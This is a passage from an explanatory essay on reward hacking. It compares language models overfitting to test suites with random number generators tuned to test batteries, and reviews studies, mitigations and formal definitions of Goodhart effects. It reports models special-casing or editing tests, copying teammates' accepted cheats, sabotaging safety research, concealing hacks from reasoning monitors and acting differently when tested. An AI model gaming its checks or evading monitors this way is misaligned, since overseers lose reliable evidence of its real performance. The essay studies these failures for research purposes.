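where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. If p is 1%, 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 4.2σ, and ten times as many allow 4.7σ. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation can't raise this limit and risks exploiting errors in the proxy. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, a curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

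Whether a flawed verifier does harm depends on which errors it makes and whether training can exploit them. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained models on flawed verifiers while an exact checker recorded the true reward. Models trained for comparison ended with an average true reward of 0.871. Two runs with a verifier that tended to give too much credit ended at 0.667 and 0.639. Training with another flawed verifier, a judge, ended at 0.865, almost the same as the comparison.

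Hacks that fail get no reward, so training does not reinforce them. The Qwen team reviewed a model's attempts at its training tasks and found that 60% of the attempts passed. The model overfitted to visible tests in 30% of attempts, and 52% of those passed. It retrieved an existing solution in 4% of attempts, and 72% of those passed. Training on this reward would tend to encourage retrieval more than overfitting. The pass rates don't prove that overfitting makes an attempt less likely to pass, because agents may overfit more often on harder tasks.

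Reward hacking learned on some tasks can also spread to others. Anthropic trained Mythos 5.1 on some computer-use tasks that accidentally rewarded guessing login details, and the model then used related hacks in tasks it had not trained on. According to Rogero, Anthropic found in research published in November 2025 that learning to reward hack also greatly increased deception and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

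### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also start cheating without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments on problems from ImpossibleBench. All agents were told not to bypass the tests or write special cases for them, and to report any task they could not complete. Working alone, 7% of agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna broke the rule. In another experiment, 4 of 68 agents cheated when they were not told how acceptance worked, and 30 of 68 cheated when the instructions added that code passing the visible tests is accepted.

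Vaid then placed agents in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid suggests that agents may take acceptance as permission, or may learn from the record a method that works where every correct program fails. The results support both explanations, because agents copied accepted cheats most often but also copied many rejected ones. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway.

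The effect varied with the model and the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that the study of transmissible reward hacking found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, was far more likely than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to copy hacks. In Vaid's networks of 256 gpt-5.6-luna agents, cheating on one problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on another.

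### What reduced hacking

Developers can change the instructions, the environment or the training. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) changed the training by modifying the advantage, the weight that determines how strongly training reinforces an attempt. The table compares this with measures from the other studies:

| Measure | Model and setting | Hacking rate before | Hacking rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
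| Strict instructions to stop and report flawed tests | GPT-5, puzzles with contradictory tests | 92% | 1% |
| Option to flag the task and stop | GPT-5, bug fixes with contradictory tests | 54% | 9% |
| Modified advantage | Qwen3-8B, training | 75.2% | 16.0% |
| Task-quality judge and monitoring of behaviour | Qwen model, bug fixes | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | gpt-5.6-luna, teams | 96% | 68% |

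The results in the first two rows don't carry over to every setting. On bug fixes, a stricter prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54%, and the option to stop had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Early warnings helped in Vaid's teams. When the record contained one cheat and didn't show whether it had been accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

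Hiding the tests reduced cheating on ImpossibleBench almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved more of their performance on those tasks and stopped them from editing the tests, but they could still write code that recognised particular inputs. Neither option would remove the problem in training, because even a hidden test is no longer held out once it contributes to the reward.

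More thorough visible tests had mixed effects in SpecBench. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 percentage points to 9. On the compiler task it grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed. Extra tests seem to help when an agent could already write a better program but the original tests didn't require one.

Monitors that read an agent's work have similar limits. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, Claude models detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on puzzles but only 42% to 65% of it on bug fixes. A monitor's verdict can also become a proxy if it is used as part of the reward. Vaid describes a 2025 study in which agents trained this way kept hacking but stopped revealing it in their written reasoning.

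In another approach, inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that hacking is allowed. The model then doesn't learn to hack against instructions, and developers can still see where their tests are weak. Rogero calls this more successful than Anthropic's further training on human feedback, but notes that it has gaps and that researchers don't have a good understanding of why it works.

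In the Qwen team's results, honest solutions rose from 40% to 61% of the tasks while hacked ones almost disappeared. If the two rates add up to the total pass rate, it fell from about 69% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at passed tests would have preferred the model that hacked.

The Qwen team's two 2026 reports differ on how long such fixes last. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes new hacks that emerged late in training, after the team had closed some known loopholes. An improved blocker then "effectively eliminated" them, judging by a manual inspection. *The Verification Horizon*, published a few months later, concludes that no fixed reward function can stay effective as models improve, and that developers must keep revising their tests and monitors.

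## Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

The Qwen team's view is that no fixed reward function stays effective. Designers of number generators had already reached a similar view about test batteries. Haramoto, Matsumoto and Saito wrote in *Pseudo Random Number Generators* (2019) that statistical tests "can find only poor generators, but cannot find good generators".

Their example was xorshift128+, which Chrome, Firefox and Safari used to produce random numbers for web pages. Its designer started with 272 possible sets of constants. The SmallCrush battery rejected 131, Crush narrowed the rest to ten, and BigCrush left eight. Haramoto and colleagues then found similar flaws in seven of the eight. Triples of successive outputs look random when plotted in a cube, but those whose first number is below 2⁻²², about one in four million, cluster on a few planes. The researchers knew where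 to look because they had analysed the formula. They had a rival generator to recommend, and the flaw would spoil few simulations. Even so, choosing constants by whether they pass the tests amounts to training on the tests by hand.

The two cases correspond as follows:

| Role | Number generators | Models that write code |
|---|---|---|
| Measure used to select or reward | test battery | visible test suite |
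| Evidence of failure | a distinguisher | an input that gives a wrong result |
| Independent check | a battery that played no part in the design | held-out tests |
| Assurance without testing | analysis of the formula, or a proof based on a hard problem | sometimes a proof about one program, but none about the model |

No published work seems to compare generator testing with reward hacking directly, so the table combines two separate literatures. The closest parallel is the Fermat test for prime numbers. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, discusses this test. It picks a random number a below the number being tested, n, and checks whether aⁿ leaves remainder a when divided by n. Primes always pass and most other numbers fail, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561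 (3 × 11 × 17).

A random number that passes the Fermat test is almost certainly prime. But if an AI system searches for a number that passes and also has a property that is rare among primes and common among other numbers, it may well return a Carmichael number. ARC compares this to an AI system that makes sensor readings look good by tampering with the sensors. In both cases, a test that works on ordinary examples can fail on examples found by searching.

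### Policies ranked in the wrong order

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is the average total reward. Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one.

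They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, because a set of clean rooms with a higher proxy reward is never worth less to the owner. If it rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner.

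Such safe simplifications disappear when policies can make random choices. Any unhackable proxy must then rank all policies as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. The proof is short if a policy can toss a biased coin at the start to choose which of two other policies to follow. The coin can then mix the best policy with the worst in any proportion. Any third policy has the same true reward as one of these mixtures and the same proxy reward as one of them. If those two mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them beats the third policy on one reward and loses to it on the other, so the proxy is hackable. If they never differ, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

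With a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists. In theory, this theorem favours choosing among 272 sets of constants over training a network. But it doesn't show how to find such a proxy, and BigCrush was evidently not one for xorshift128+.

The visible tests in SpecBench's compiler task are a clear example of a hackable proxy, since the lookup table passed more of them than the real compiler did but fewer of the held-out tests. Generators' scores on randomness tests are also hackable if entropy is the true measure, as the policy that always writes 0101… shows.

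The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the true reward is an average over what the agent does. Randomness can't be such an average, because a score for individual strings makes the fair coin an optimal policy only if all strings score the same, and then every other policy is optimal too. The designers would have to score batches of strings or add a reward for variety. Programs don't have this problem, because a developer wants each program to be good, so a correct reward could exist in principle.

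Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and that their definition may be too strict because it counts a policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward even if training would never find it. Their example is a dishwashing robot that happens to solve climate change. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the related criticism that we can't tell from hackability whether the policy that training produces will do good or harm.

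### How far training moves from familiar behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking by its outcome. The definition starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy.

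In one simulation, a few self-driving cars help to regulate motorway traffic. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times, because the two go together when people drive normally. But the trained cars blocked the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway sped up while the drivers behind the blockage waited indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on how badly this can go:

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

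Both gains are relative to the base policy, r is the correlation under that policy, and each σ is a standard deviation under it. The χ² term measures how far the trained policy has moved from the base policy. It is large if the trained policy often does things the base policy did very rarely.

Suppose a model passes one coding task in eight and passing has a correlation of 0.6 with true quality. If developers discard the failed attempts, the proxy gain is about 2.6 standard deviations and χ² is 7, so the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.9 standard deviations. Now suppose training instead makes the model always use one trick that it originally used once in 1,000 attempts. The proxy gain is the same, but χ² is 999 and the formula's lower bound is far below zero, so the true reward could rise or collapse. It is therefore much safer to use tests to filter a model's attempts than to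 train the model to pass them.

The researchers turned the formula into a penalty on χ² and tested it in simulations. In one, a policy gave insulin to diabetic patients, and the proxy put too much weight on cost. The base policy had a true reward of −72.6 (in thousands). Training on the proxy alone lowered this to −599, while training with the best penalty strength raised it to −47.6. But the researchers chose that strength using the true reward, which a developer normally can't measure. The right strength also depends on r, which is unknown for the same reason. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this work by training against all proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward, instead of one.

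By this definition, the average NIST score can be a useful proxy for Pasqualini and Parton's editing agent, which starts with too few ones, because a higher score usually goes with a more random-looking string. The score can be useless for their appending agent. If that agent starts by choosing bits like fair coin flips, its scores vary only by luck, so they can't correlate with any difference in true quality.

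### Errors with long tails

A third approach looks at how large a proxy's errors can be. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as

M = G + ξ

where G is the true goal and ξ is the error. They treat optimisation as keeping only the candidates with the highest M, and ask what happens to G as the selection gets stricter. If the error is independent of the goal, the answer depends on the tail of its distribution, which describes how often very large errors occur:

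| Goal | Error | Average goal under stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| normal | normal | keeps rising |
| bounded | exponential | rises, then levels off |
| bounded | power law, with many extreme values | rises, then falls back to its level without selection |

In the last case, nearly every candidate with an extreme score has it because of an extreme error, so the score is no longer much evidence about the goal. The paper suggests a rough limit for such cases. With a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, selecting a group narrower than the top 49% can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%.

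Results can be worse if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the average goal falls without limit, because the largest errors occur where the goal is lowest. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give another in which the goal falls to its minimum. They also show that if the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, dependence does little damage and the average goal still rises.

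The average NIST score can't exceed 1, so it has no long tail. It is still unsafe to optimize, because its error depends strongly on how random the string is. Some of the most regular strings get the scores that most overstate their randomness.

Software tests have bounded scores too, but the harm a faulty program can do is unbounded. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, discussing fixed tests in general, suggest that if a test score has no long tail but the true consequences do, the danger of optimising the score may depend mainly on how bad the worst consequences are. They call this speculative because their theorems assume independence, which probably doesn't hold here.

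They also suggest averaging several measures, which reduces errors that are independent of each other. The average NIST score already does this, but averaging can't remove an error that every test shares, and none of the NIST tests penalises repeated sequences. Their suggestion of picking one test at random for each episode can't remove a shared error either, because the agent's expected reward stays the same. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes Wang and Huang's more general theorem that an agent optimising a finite set of measurements must put too little effort into whatever those measurements leave out.

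### The case for maximising the proxy anyway

In *Constructing Goodhart*, John Wentworth points out that it is surprisingly hard to build a simple model in which optimising a good proxy does harm. If the proxy is the goal plus unrelated noise, optimising the proxy harder improves the goal on average under a wide range of assumptions. He quotes John Maxwell, who wrote that in this case "you're still best off maximizing the heck out of that proxy".

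A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a proxy score is the sum of true quality and noise, which follow independent bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. Out of 1,000 candidates, the one with the highest proxy score will have a true quality averaging about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 3.2 for the candidate with the highest true quality. On average, half of the winning score is noise, but no other way of choosing by proxy score does better. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* reaches the same conclusion for independent errors without long tails, and advises going "full speed ahead". *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) goes further and argues that some errors in a reward help training.

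Wentworth then asks why proxies so often fail in practice. His example is the old story of a Soviet nail factory that is judged by the number of nails it makes, and so makes huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. If the factory starts with a mould that is far too big, a smaller one gives more and better nails. Once the factory has made every change that increases output without making the nails worse, it can produce more only by making them smaller or weaker. This may still help for a while if the nails were better than they needed to be, but eventually it does harm.

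A reader's comment under the post gives a numerical example of this. Suppose you want to maximise x + y but can measure only x, and (x, y) must lie on a circle of radius √2 around the origin. The best point is (1, 1), with a total of 2. Maximising x leads to (√2, 0), with a total of about 1.41. Wentworth replied that the example works better if the point can also lie inside the circle. Starting from the centre, increasing x then improves the total until the point reaches the edge.

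The editing agent starts with a lot of room to improve, while a fair coin is already as random as possible. Wentworth's argument therefore supports tuning a bad generator to randomness tests up to a point, but not pushing its score past that of a random source.

Language models probably go through both stages. A model that can't yet program can improve a lot by passing more tests honestly. This fits experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, where the true reward at first rose along with the proxy. But developers have no equivalent of the fair coin's average score by which to judge when to stop.

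### What makes hacking easier or harder to detect

Randomness has an exact definition, so a test that can tell a generator's output from random output has indisputably found a flaw. Most software tasks are only partly specified. When a model writes special cases for the tests, reviewers have to decide whether it cheated, misunderstood the task or did its best, which makes reward hacking harder to detect than test-tuning in a generator. But when a task is fully specified, faults are easier to prove in software, because a single wrong answer shows that the program is faulty, whereas no single output can prove that a generator is.

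A generator should also match a distribution, whereas most tasks require only a good result. A generator's scores can therefore be suspiciously good, which exposes some tuning without a new test. An honest solution would get a perfect score on a software test suite, so a successful hack is harder to notice there. Impossible tasks like those in ImpossibleBench avoid this problem because a perfect score on them is a sign of hacking.

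Developers of language models have no equivalent of the security proofs that exist for some cryptographic generators. They can sometimes prove that one program meets a formal specification, but the proof doesn't cover the next program the model writes. They have to rely on tests and review, which makes hacking harder to rule out. Ordinary generators have no security proof either, so they differ less from language models in this respect. Still, a designer can calculate the period of the Mersenne Twister and how evenly its output is spread, and nobody can do a similar calculation for the behavior of a large neural network.

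The amount of optimisation differs too. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* measures it by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions before and after optimisation. For drawing candidates at random until one passes, the divergence is the negative logarithm of the chance of passing, so keeping 8 of 272 sets of constants is about 5 bits of optimisation. Choosing the best of 10,000 random strings is about 12 bits. A policy that always writes the same 100-bit string is 100 bits away from a fair coin. Training can get that far because each round starts from the policy the previous round improved, while picking from a list starts afresh with each candidate.

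More optimisation makes a policy more likely to find a rare weakness in the tests, which a reviewer may not think to check for. But developers can save the model at each stage of training and see when its visible and held-out scores begin to separate. Designers of generators seldom publish their failed attempts. The designer of xorshift128+ did, and Haramoto and colleagues used his counts to argue that if most sets of constants were bad, a slightly different battery would probably reject the last eight as well.

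A generator that a person tuned to one test battery can still pass another. According to PCG's website, its designer built the generators to pass BigCrush "with plenty of headroom", which supports Wartel and Hill's suspicion that she had the battery in mind. PCG also passed when she later ran PractRand, which was a held-out test because she hadn't considered it during the design.

The last difference is that a language model may detect that it is being tested. NIST warns that agents able to run code have many ways to subvert an evaluation, and cites METR's finding that models had changed tests or scoring code to get a higher score. A generator can't change its tests or scoring code, and it produces the same numbers from a given seed whether or not it is being tested, so a test result also applies to later use. If a model detects a test and behaves differently elsewhere, even a held-out test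 can give the wrong result. This makes hacking much harder to detect, though a model, unlike a generator, can reveal a hack in its written reasoning.

However, hacking doesn't depend on this kind of awareness, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) also notes. In the sensor tampering case that worries ARC, even the system itself has no way to tell a good outcome from a faked one, so asking it would not help.
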